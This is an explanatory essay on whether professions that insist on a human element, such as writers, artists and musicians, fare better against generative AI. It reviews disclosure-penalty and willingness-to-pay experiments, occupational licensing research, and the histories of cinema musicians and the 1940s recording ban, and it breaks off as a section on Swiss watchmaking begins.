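# Do professions that insist on a human element fare better against AI?

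## The claim and how it can be tested

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, computer code and mathematical proofs on request. Some members of the professions that do such work publicly assert that a person must take part for the work to have its value, or most of it. This assertion is a human-element claim. Other work is interchangeable output, which means that the buyer judges the finished product and does not care whether a person or a machine made it. For example, readers may want a novel to be written by a person, while a warehouse owner who orders stock-keeping software mostly wants it to work.

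If the professions that say "a human must do this" turned out to be doing well, the claim might be protecting them, or the professions that can make it convincingly might have had safer work to begin with. Their success alone would not show that the claim works.

As of December 2026, AI systems write fluent prose, compose songs and build working software on request, and they have proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. The share of American workers who report using AI on the job doubled to 40% between 2023 and 2025, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026).

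The claim has two versions that are easily confused. The first, about quality, is that people have better taste than machines and so make things that other people like more. The second, about origin, is that buyers want a person to have made the thing, even when a machine's version is just as good. A better machine can refute the first version but not the second, which depends on what buyers want, as shown by how they spend their money.

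### Substitutes, complements and exposure

Economists call a technology a substitute for a worker when it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement when it raises demand. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the examples of self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable. A technology's effect depends largely on how tasks fit together. For a single task, a firm picks whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine. But the firm usually needs every task done, and a car with a welded chassis still needs its brakes installed. So a machine that takes over one task can raise the value of the person who does the next one. The human-element claim amounts to saying that the work includes a task no machine can take over at any price, namely being the person who did it.

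AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems could do or speed up. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task as exposed when AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. It then weights each task by the time workers spend on it:

exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × credit for what AI can do)

An occupation scores 0.6 if its workers spend 60% of their time on fully exposed tasks and the rest on tasks where AI is no help. This does not mean that 60% of the jobs will disappear, or that anyone has adopted the technology. "Equal quality" refers to the product, so the score doesn't reflect whether buyers care who made it. An advertising copywriter and a poet could score about the same even if their customers differ greatly in how much they care.

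### How the claim could help

Buyers might pay more for a work because they believe a person made it, and this extra amount is called the human-made premium. The disclosure penalty is the drop in a work's rating or price when people learn that AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) surveys many studies in which the label "AI-made" lowered people's opinion of the same painting, piece of music or headline. But people can rate a work without spending anything, so willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for something, is a stricter measure when real money is at stake. Experiments that use it have produced conflicting results.

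The economist Alex Imas makes the broad case for optimism in *What will be scarce?*, arguing that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and shift their spending towards a "relational sector". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined this as goods and services in which a person's involvement is part of the value. It includes teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. Such sectors together already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, and rich households spend disproportionately on them.

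Philip Trammell, also an economist, doubts that this will hold up labour's share of income in the long run. Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that a theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket, yet people spend far more in total on films. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector come to less than 0.6% of national output. Time is part of the reason, since an evening at a play can't be spent on other activities, which keep getting better. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have probably spent more on human performers than the poor ever since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, presumably because inventors kept supplying new things to buy. Imas replies in the essay that labour's aggregate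 share may indeed fall, and that the argument concerns where the remaining jobs will be. That narrower position seems easier to defend, though it is less comforting to a profession that wants to keep its present numbers.

A profession can do without buyers' sympathy if an institution reserves its work for people. Sociologists call this occupational closure, meaning rules, such as union contracts, licences or hiring norms, that limit who or what may do a kind of work. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, count lawyers and physicians among the workers whom such rules protect, because the law requires a licensed person to answer for the result even when AI did part of the job. This protection may not last, because a licence certifies human judgment that is scarce. According to *Institutions for the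 Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), once AI makes judgment plentiful, the limited number of licence holders may keep the price up while the cost of the work collapses, and the gap between the two may become a political target.

The claim might also help members by preserving their standing and morale. Conlon and Schwardmann had people design small computer games with an AI coding agent and sold the results alongside games that an AI had designed alone. More than 80% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and 71.5% would pay for a personal link to it. Those who then watched the AI design a game by itself were somewhat less proud of the next game they designed, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant. Such pride is useful to a profession that has to attract recruits, but the experiment did not test whether a public claim protects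 it.

### How it could hurt

Confidence in the human contribution can slow the adoption of AI. Before they saw the AI's idea, the amateurs in the same experiment expected players to value their games at 9 cents more than the AI's, and designers from creative industries expected a lead of 17 cents. Both groups were wrong about whose games players would value more. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that workers who do not expect a machine to replace them have little reason to retrain. People who refuse AI tools also forgo any gain in speed, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Over 70% of the experimental studies in their review used simple, well-defined tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to how much speed a novelist or a research mathematician would give up by not using the tools.

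Buyers usually cannot tell from a text or a picture whether a person made it, so someone has to verify that, and someone has to pay for the verification. McGurk and Khachaturov favour verification systems but warn that they can turn into surveillance of how people work, that the platforms running them may keep the premium, and that the poorest workers may be unable to afford a certificate. A yes-or-no label also does not fit work that mixes human and machine effort. They propose a standard of "constitutive human presence", which work meets if the buyer is paying for a particular person's judgment, attention or responsibility. This standard is sensible, but it is harder to check than a ban on AI would be.

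Finally, the claim can lose its credibility. A profession that has told the public for years that no machine could do its work is in an awkward position when a machine does it. Players in the game experiment rated the AI's designs as more creative than the professionals', even though creativity is where people might have been expected to keep an advantage. This result doesn't refute the argument that human origin matters in itself, but an audience that has seen the argument about ability fail may not listen closely to the one about origin.

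### Ownership is a separate claim

An author who demands payment from an AI company for training a model on her novels is asserting a right over work she has already written. Her demand would be just as strong if readers were happy with machine-written novels, and perhaps stronger, since a model trained on her work would then be competing with her. A programmer who sees code as interchangeable output could make the same demand about code.

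The human-element claim is about who should do future work and what that work will be worth. A profession can press this claim alongside a claim over training data in the same negotiation. But a settlement over training data is no evidence that buyers value the human element, so a test of whether the human-element claim pays should exclude money from such a settlement.

### What "faring better" can mean

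A profession can fare better in price, total income, number of jobs, ease of entry, control over the work, or prestige, and these do not move together. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with two occupations that computers seemed equally likely to wipe out about forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Total pay (wages times employment, ignoring any change in hours) fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Which group did better depends on whether we measure the pay of clerks who kept their jobs or the chances of people trying to become clerks.

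Their explanation is that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software removed the simple tasks from accounting work, so the remaining job required more expertise and fewer people qualified for it. Scanners and inventory systems removed the hard tasks from inventory work and opened the job to almost anyone. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the similar example of taxi drivers, who lost the advantage of knowing the streets when GPS arrived. Their wages fell and the number of drivers rose. The idea comes from the two economists' study *Expertise*, which classifies a task as expert or inexpert relative to the occupation. Basic coding is routine for a senior engineer but most of what a junior engineer has to offer, so the same tool can help the senior and harm the junior. Researchers can look for this difference by comparing age groups in payroll records.

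A profession can charge a premium for human work and still lose most of its income. Suppose a town's illustrators receive 1,000 commissions a year at $500 each, for a total of $500,000. When AI image generators arrive, the illustrators insist on the value of human work, and 30% of their buyers agree, stay, and pay 20% more. The illustrators now receive 300 commissions at $600 each, or $180,000, which is 64% less than before. In general, if a fraction *s* of buyers stays and pays a premium *p*, income is *s*(1 + *p*) times what it was. With 30% staying, the illustrators would have to charge about $1,667 per commission to earn as much as before.

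If the illustrators instead win a contract that reserves 600 commissions for people at the old price, nobody pays a premium and income is $300,000. That is still 40% below where it started, but well above what the loyal buyers brought in.

But neither figure measures the effect of the claim, because that depends on what would have happened without it. If only 100 buyers would have stayed anyway, at $500 each, the illustrators would have earned $50,000, so persuading the others to stay and pay more earned them an extra $130,000 during the collapse. Published figures seldom include an estimate of earnings without the claim.

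### Why comparisons between professions mislead

Suppose also that each illustrator handles 50 commissions a year. Twenty people used to earn $25,000 a year each, and with the premium, six earn $30,000 each. A survey of working illustrators would find them better paid than before because it would leave out the fourteen who no longer work as illustrators. This is a selection effect, a misleading comparison between groups that differed for reasons other than the thing under study.

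Comparing professions makes the same problem worse. Therapists can say that a human must do their work, while people who transcribe recordings mostly cannot. But if therapists keep their jobs, the claim may have played no part, since their clients already wanted a human therapist before generative AI. Matching professions by exposure score helps only a little. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently when their tasks form chains, or when one task that AI cannot do is a bottleneck for the rest.

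Research on licensing has faced this problem for decades. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality*, by Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, reports a consensus that licensed workers earn more than unlicensed ones. But surgeons would probably earn more than waiters even without a licence, so it is better to compare workers within one occupation. Dispensing opticians, for example, need a licence in 21 of the 50 US states, so researchers can compare opticians in those states with opticians elsewhere. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) did this across many occupations in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. Clement (2020), in *The (negative) value of a job license*, reports their estimates that licensing raises average wages by 15% but cuts employment by 29%.

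Results from this design are still disputed. Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, also compared licensed and unlicensed workers in the same occupation, using data on 4.5 million workers over 30 years. The study found almost no change in pay and over 7% more people in the occupation after licensing. Redbird's explanation is that a licence gives outsiders a published route into work that had previously gone to people with connections. Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018), in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, disputed the study and pointed to earlier research in which employment fell and wages rose. This disagreement is a reason to expect less from the evidence on AI, which is much newer and more limited.

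It is useful to compare screenwriters under a contract with those outside it, or books with a human-made label with similar books without one. Authors who apply for a label may differ from those who do not, so the cleanest test shows people the same work with or without the label, at random. Such an experiment can measure the premium for labelled work, but not how many people have left the profession.

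Some claims have no comparison group. Clement notes that Kleiner and Soltas could say little about medicine and law because every state licenses them. The same problem arises when a whole profession makes the human-element claim at once. About the best one can do then is follow that profession from before the machine arrived until well after.

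## Experiments on whether people pay more for human-made work

In most experiments on the human-made premium, researchers randomly label the same work as made by a human or by AI. The AI label fairly consistently lowers ratings when participants only have to rate the work, but a negative effect is much harder to find when they have to give up money or time.

### Ratings of writing

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, report 16 preregistered experiments on poems and short stories, with plans filed before data collection and 27,491 participants. In the first, in March 2023, 1,342 people each read a poem by the chatbot ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written it and the others that "a poet" had. Everyone rated it from 1 to 7 for quality, creativity and enjoyment, and the ChatGPT label lowered all three scores. Across the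 experiments, the label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so a poem that would have scored 5 would score about 4.7. Participants received a fixed fee and bought nothing.

In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a small penalty for AI-generated creative writing that researchers could not get rid of. They swapped poetry for prose, changed the emotional tone, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but no change to the text reduced it consistently. Asking 3,590 people to judge either artistic merit or coherence and logic made no difference. Showing people articles about AI's impressive abilities did not reliably reduce the penalty, and neither did giving the program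 a name and a gender.

In the last three experiments, which matter most to working writers, readers who learned that a person had used AI as a tool for a story rated it as harshly as if AI had written it alone. The researchers tested this with both prize-winning stories by human authors and stories by ChatGPT. A writer who admits to a little help from AI therefore risks the full penalty, which is a reason not to disclose it.

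In one experiment with 2,755 readers, the label reduced readers' enjoyment of the writing but had no significant effect on their ratings of its quality or creativity.

### Pictures next to AI pictures

Blaine Horton Jr., a doctoral candidate at Columbia Business School, had already found a similar penalty for pictures in 2023, in six experiments with Sheena Iyengar and a co-author. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered the ratings, most of all for how expensive a picture seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. In the second, 415 people saw either only AI labels, no labels, or a notice that the images were a mixture. The AI label still made pictures seem cheaper and less skilful, but it no longer changed ratings of colour or complexity, apparently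 because showing both labels together had inflated the first result.

The same contrast can work in an artist's favour. In the third experiment, 405 people looked at two paintings in turn. They rated the second painting, labelled as human-made, higher when the first was labelled as AI-made than when both were labelled as human-made. Two more experiments, with 789 and 709 people, showed the same effect on ratings of creativity. This suggests that painters might gain from showing their work next to AI paintings. But the gallery supposedly selling the paintings was fictitious, and people who estimated what a painting was worth did not have to buy it. The experiments were also run when AI pictures were still new to most people.

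### Paying to finish a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked readers to bid money as well as give their opinions. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each received $2.50 and a 50-cent bonus to bid with.

All participants first read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and a note that the story they were about to read was representative of his writing. OpenAI's model GPT-4 had actually written the story in imitation of Brown. The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel and whose student has used AI for an assignment. Half the participants were told nothing more and so assumed Brown was the author, while the other half read that ChatGPT had written it.

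The story broke off just as the professor began to answer the student's email. Participants then stated the most they would pay, out of their 50 cents, to read the ending. They also stated the longest they would spend typing out a text to read it, up to six minutes. The researchers would then pick money or time at random and draw a random amount of it. Anyone whose stated maximum was at least that amount would give it up and get the ending, and the others would not get the ending.

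Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. It rewards honest answers because the stated maximum determines whether a participant buys, but not how much she pays. If the ending is worth 20 cents to her and she says 30, she may have to pay 25 for it. If she says 10, she may miss the chance to buy it for 15.

After bidding, participants rated the story on seven statements, including one that the narrator sounded authentic. The required typing time turned out to be one minute, so everyone willing to work that long read the ending and then typed.

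The AI label lowered the ratings by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). It hardly changed behaviour. Average bids differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1%, the time people offered to work differed by less than 2%, and reading time fell by about 2%. Chance could easily explain all three differences.

When Abel and Johnson asked directly, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Most of the first group said this was because human writing is more meaningful, and nearly two thirds also mentioned writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who had seen the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who believed Brown had written it, and spent slightly less time reading it, but bid about the same.

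The experiment is better evidence against a large premium than against a small one. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more on average. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations would therefore predict bids only about 1.3 cents lower, or 7–8% of the average bid, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Participants also bid in the middle of a story, when readers want to know how it ends, whereas someone browsing in a bookshop can still put the book down on seeing the label. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this limit but point out that reading time, which they measured from the first line, barely changed either.

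### Games, songs and auctions

Conlon and Schwardmann's game market also used real payments. Players bid up to $1, by the same method as Abel and Johnson's readers, to play a redesigned game instead of the plain original. In the first study, they bid an average of 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for games that a person had designed with an AI coding agent. Some players knew who had designed each game. If players valued having a human designer, the lead for AI-designed games should have been smaller among those who knew. Across the studies, that lead was 6.8 cents among players who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference well within chance.

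Players who saw no labels had not guessed which games were made by people. They put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the people's. Players who saw the labels recalled them correctly for 92.8% of the games, so inattention does not explain the result either. Telling some players that their payment would go to the human designer made no difference to their bids.

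Conlon and Schwardmann see little hope in this for strategies that emphasise a human hand in production. I am a little more cautious about drawing that conclusion, for two reasons.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, the premium could be as high as 6 or 7 cents, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference. Every "human" game was also partly an AI's work, since the coding agent wrote the code. If players react to mixed work as Raj and colleagues' readers did, they will mark down both labels equally, and comparing the two will show no difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who direct an AI than about people who work without one.

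The results for music are less favorable to AI. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) describe two experiments from 2024 with German-speaking listeners. The figures here come from their working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*. In one experiment, 425 people heard electronic dance music, and an AI label did not lower their ratings. In the other, 1,248 people compared human-made and AI-made songs. They liked the AI songs better, but telling them that a song was made by AI reduced both their wish to hear it again and their willingness to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. The article does not say whether listeners paid with real money, so the result is hard to compare with those from the games.

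Auctions of physical objects come closer to ordinary shopping. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, set out to find human and AI pictures that people could not tell apart and then auction them in a laboratory. Consumers were indifferent between the two, according to the title of their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

Heinrich (2026) registered a larger version, *Valuing AI Art*, with the same colleagues. They planned to recruit 1,068 people from the general population to bid for small art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. Each participant would have £12 and enter ten auctions against three other bidders, but only one of the auctions would count. The highest bidder would win but pay only the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the object was worth to them. Every participant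 would know whether the items were human-made or AI-made. The team predicted lower bids for the AI items, despite the earlier indifference, and the planned sample is large enough to detect a gap of roughly 58 pence. On 23 July 2026 Hamburg University of Technology announced a working paper by the team, *A Silver Lining?*, but the announcement gives no results.

A news experiment shows that people's beliefs about an image can differ greatly from its label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether a credit or label appeared. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Many participants thought even the real photograph was fake, and those who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the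 newsletter. However, the experiment did not randomly assign these beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

### What people say and what they pay

In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But Abel and Johnson found that readers who said they valued human writing bid no more for it. A profession that sells directly to the public should probably treat such polls as a measure of goodwill, and look for evidence from sales before it raises prices or turns down AI tools.

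Ratings can also fail to predict payments when no human author is involved. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated texts from four AI models and bid for access to them. Participants had consistent tastes in style, but their aesthetic ratings had no significant relationship with their bids. That sample is small, and in both the story and the game experiments people bid more for what they rated highly. So the gap between ratings and bids in the story experiment may mean that readers used their ratings to express a view about AI but enjoyed the story no less. It may also mean that the effect on bids was too small to detect.

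Opinions of a work still matter when the person judging it isn't the one paying for it. An editor or prize jury might mark down a manuscript for AI involvement even if readers would have bought it at the same price. None of these experiments tested such judges, but a profession that depends on them has more reason to care about the disclosure penalty than one that sells directly to customers.

### Why a human maker might matter

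One explanation is that people reward effort. In one of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, perceived effort explained the penalty better than any other factor, although perceived authenticity was the strongest factor across the series. This kind of analysis cannot show whether readers judged the effort before they disliked the story, since readers who already dislike a text may then decide that it took no effort. The game experiment counts against effort as a reason to pay more. The players in its first study had just designed games and knew how much work it took, yet they paid no premium for other people's games.

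There is better evidence that connection with the maker matters, at least to how people feel. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes five experiments with over 1,500 people. In the first, museum visitors looked at AI-generated paintings of suffering people, such as miners and disaster survivors. Visitors who believed an AI had made the paintings felt less empathy for the people depicted than those who believed they were by Jamie Kendricks, an invented artist. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a study by Wu and Holmes, in which music brought fewer stories to listeners' minds when it was labeled as AI, even if a person had composed it. Neither result involves payment. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that familiarity between a particular maker and buyer might create a premium where a label alone does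 not. That seems plausible to me for a novelist with devoted readers, but much less so for an anonymous supplier of stock pictures.

Status is an older explanation than either. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* retells the economist Thorstein Veblen's 1899 comparison of a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy. Veblen argued that even if nobody could see a difference, people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was, partly because owning it displays wealth. The laboratory studies can hardly test this, because participants bid in private and had nothing to show off afterwards. A premium based on status could therefore exist in galleries and concert halls without appearing in any of these studies.

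Finally, people may prefer human-made work because they dislike AI. Zhang and Gosline, in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, studied persuasive writing by people, by AI and by both together. According to MIT Sloan, knowing the source made participants favour the human work but did not make them think less of the AI work. If this holds more widely, a profession has more to gain from labelling its own work as human-made than from requiring labels on AI work. Horton's second experiment suggests that people do dislike AI, since an AI label lowered price estimates compared with no label. But most participants had probably assumed that the unlabelled pictures were human-made, so the comparison cannot separate liking for people from dislike of AI.

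### When AI work is cheap or carries no label

Most of these experiments offer human and AI work on the same terms, which real markets seldom do. Suppose a client values an illustration at $600 if a person drew it and $500 if an AI did, a premium of 20%. At $500 for either, the client hires the illustrator. But if the AI version costs $5, the client gains $495 by taking it and only $100 by hiring the illustrator. In general, a buyer chooses the human version only if

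extra value of human origin > human price − AI price

The client in the example still prefers human work as much as before, but not nearly enough to pay $495 more for it.

Sales data fit this worry but cannot prove it. Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that a popular image platform's sales rose after it allowed labelled AI-generated images, while human creators lost ground. Fortune (2026) describes an app marketplace where AI-made products were less popular. Zhang, the researcher it quotes, suggests that inexperienced people were using AI to build worse apps, or that customers valued scarcity and a human contribution. Only the second explanation would help a profession that insists on a human element.

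Without labels, AI work can benefit from the premium people place on human-made work. *Beauty Is Human* analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the gap was about the same for AI pictures as for human ones. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of participants picked an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it.

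Undisclosed AI work can also lower the price of human work. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a print they know to be human-made and $60 for one they know to be AI-made. If half the prints on a website are AI-made and nobody can tell which, a sensible buyer offers about $80. Artists who need $90 to cover their costs then leave. Once AI prints make up 80% of the stock, the offer falls to $68, and more artists leave. A label that buyers trust, which the Authors Guild hopes to provide for books, can interrupt this decline if enough buyers would actually pay $100 for a human-made print.

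## Cinema musicians and Swiss watchmakers: two earlier tests

The experiments above took minutes, but a new machine can affect a profession for decades. Long before generative AI, two crafts responded to new technology by insisting on the human element. American cinema musicians appealed to the public after sound film arrived, but most lost their jobs. Swiss watchmaking also lost most of its jobs after quartz watches arrived, but mechanical watches later made a recovery that hardly anyone had predicted.

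### The campaign against "canned music"

Silent films needed live music, and by 1926 about 22,000 musicians played in American theatres, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). They made up nearly a fifth of the musicians' union, the American Federation of Musicians. Studios began to release films with recorded music that year, and after *The Jazz Singer* came out in 1927, the equipment spread quickly to cinemas across the country. By Leiter's figures, an orchestra of fifteen at $60 a week each cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. Leaving aside running costs, the owner got that money back in about four months.

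Some union branches, especially the one in St. Louis, wanted musicians to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, the union's president, feared that the studios would offer good players annual salaries to leave the union, so he chose to appeal to the public instead. The union paid for the campaign with a 2% tax on members, and by the end of 1928 the fund held $1.5 million, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010). Late in 1929, advertisements appeared in some 600 newspapers. TIME described one that showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled.

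The advertisements appealed almost purely to the human element. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces one about the robot's lack of a soul and another complaining that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theatres. Weber predicted in 1931 that "the public will tire of mechanical music". Leiter notes that the union avoided talk of workers against machines and argued that recordings debased the art. This argument was partly about quality, and recordings kept improving. It was also about the music's human origin, but people had played the music on the soundtrack too, so the union was really defending the players' presence in the theatre.

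Early in 1930 the union invited the public to join a Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon. By March it was advertising 1,785,229 members, according to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), and Leiter says more than three million coupons eventually arrived. Members didn't have to promise anything, and Black Gate concludes that Americans enjoyed backing an underdog as long as doing so made no difference to their own lives.

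Attendance figures support that view up to a point. Weekly cinema admissions rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. But few people could choose between the same talking picture with and without an orchestra, and many came to hear the actors speak. Losing the orchestra did not keep audiences away, but the figures don't measure what people would have paid to have it back. When a New York reporter asked six people, five said they wanted the orchestras to return, but this is weak evidence of demand, as are today's polls on human-made art.

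Leiter credits the League with slowing the loss of jobs, though he calls its success quite limited. I doubt it did even that much, because union contracts explain the delay better. Many ran for several years, so an owner who had installed sound equipment often had to keep paying the orchestra. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the period, reports that musicians in St. Louis won seven weeks' full pay in 1927 without playing, and that those who stayed on drew a weekly wage for about ninety seconds of music per show. These arrangements delayed the job losses, but by 1931 Weber admitted that a strike could no longer close a single theatre.

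### Sound film or the Depression?

The best national count of theatre musicians comes from payments of their union's tax. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) reported in its *Monthly Labor Review* that 19,780 paid it in 1928–29, 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31, a fall of about half in two years. The trade paper *Exhibitors Herald World* (1929) had put the number of theatre members at 30,000, but tax payments are firmer evidence than a round figure. The union's New York branch reported a similar loss, from 3,200 theatre jobs in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

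The Depression began in the middle of this period. To separate its effects from those of sound film, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) also studied Washington, D.C., which it believed the slump had hurt less than any other city of its size. All of Washington's cinemas converted to sound between December 1927 and the middle of 1930. Yet the musicians lost their jobs all at once, in October 1930, when their union signed a new agreement with the owners. The city's cinemas were racially segregated, and the Bureau counted the two groups of cinemas separately. The table leaves out eight relief players, who also lost their jobs.

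| Washington cinemas | Permanent musicians before the agreement | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 large theatres for white audiences, with films and stage shows | 78 | 61 |
| 5 first-class city-centre cinemas for white audiences, films only | 58 | 8 |
| 28 other cinemas for white audiences, films only | 34 | 1 |
| 12 cinemas for Black audiences | 23 | 2 |

Overall, 121 of 193 permanent jobs disappeared, or 63%. That is more than the national loss, even though the slump had largely spared the city, so sound film alone was probably enough to destroy most of these jobs. The effects of sound film and the slump can't be fully separated, because owners who negotiated in October 1930 knew about both. Elsewhere the Depression destroyed additional jobs. The Bureau found that owners who needed to cut costs dropped their stage shows first, along with the musicians who accompanied them.

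In the table, the three theatres with stage shows kept 78% of their musicians, while the films-only cinemas for white audiences kept 10%. By 1950, according to Leiter, American theatres employed 4,085 musicians, nearly all of them in opera, ballet, plays, musicals, vaudeville and burlesque. Audiences may have valued players they could see, but a singer or an acrobat on stage also needs a band that can follow the act, which a recording can't do. The figures cannot separate these two reasons.

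About a year after the agreement, the Bureau tried to trace 101 of the white musicians who had lost their jobs. Eleven had full-time work in music and 19 had part-time work. 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left Washington and 22 had no job. The Bureau could not trace the other eight. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at the same theatre for $10. Radio offered some work. One Washington station paid local musicians $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, against $8,133 in the whole of 1930, but the Bureau could not tell whether any of that money went to people who had lost cinema jobs.

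Projectionists were the workers who gained from sound. Before it arrived, Washington's white cinemas employed 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants. Afterwards they employed 107 licensed operators, and the former assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to between $40 and $85. In most unionised theatres across the country, two licensed operators now did the work of one operator and a boy helper. The new machine complemented their work, and a staffing agreement turned that into higher wages without the public having to care who ran the projector.

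New York's musicians tried once more in 1936 and 1937. They filled the Manhattan Opera House with nearly 5,000 supporters, printed 50,000 buttons and picketed cinemas across the city. According to Allegro, the national union refused to back them, and they called off the strike in July 1937 without gaining anything.

### The recording ban

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago musicians and became president of the whole union in 1940, had never worried much about the debasement of art. According to Leiter, Petrillo had argued since 1929 that musicians differed from other workers displaced by machines because they made the recordings that replaced them. They could therefore stop making those recordings. On 1 August 1942, union members stopped making records, except for the government's war effort.

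The public had supported the League but was hostile to the ban. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73% wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo and 12% opposed it. Record companies were ready to wait. They had built up large stocks of unreleased music, and a wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in the discs, limited how many records they could press anyway. They also recorded singers with choirs imitating instruments, until the union warned the leading singers that it would remember who had taken part. British musicians helped the union by blocking exports of records to the United States.

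The companies lacked new songs with instruments. Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and was soon recording almost all the new tunes. Its larger rivals, Columbia and RCA Victor, held out until their artists began looking for other labels and the violinist Jascha Heifetz signed with Decca. Petrillo even refused a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban. Columbia and RCA Victor settled in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

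The contracts eventually covered about 600 companies, each of which paid the union a fee for every record it sold. The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, and was 2.5% of the price for more expensive records. The companies had paid more than $4.5 million by the time the contracts ended in 1947.

Little of this money was meant for the people on the records. The union divided it among its local branches, which hired their own members to give free concerts. Branches at first received $10.43 per member, with a lower rate for most members of the three largest branches. Between 1947 and 1950 these musicians gave nearly 19,000 performances at veterans' hospitals, schools and other places. Some members complained that branches favoured particular players and did not always choose the unemployed. The fund was also small compared with what the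 profession had lost. Theatre musicians had earned almost $1 million a week in 1929, so the whole fund came to less than five weeks of those wages, even before adjusting for inflation.

Petrillo also gave up one of his main aims, stopping radio stations from playing records without hiring musicians. After Congress restricted union-run welfare funds in 1947, he called a second ban, which lasted through most of 1948. It ended with a new trust fund under a trustee appointed by the companies. The trustee paid union and non-union musicians to give free public performances.

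The ban did more for musicians than three million coupons had, without persuading anyone that live music was better. It is not evidence of a premium for human-made work, since according to Leiter the price of records did not rise. It worked because the companies needed new recordings and the union controlled almost everyone who could make them. It is harder to say whether the same tactic would have saved the cinema orchestras in 1928. The studios needed only a few hundred players and could pay them very well, so Weber's fear that some would leave the union was reasonable.

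### Swiss watches after quartz

A mechanical watch keeps time with a spring and gears. A quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal, which makes it cheaper and more accurate. The first quartz watch went on sale in 1969, when Swiss firms dominated the world trade in mechanical watches.

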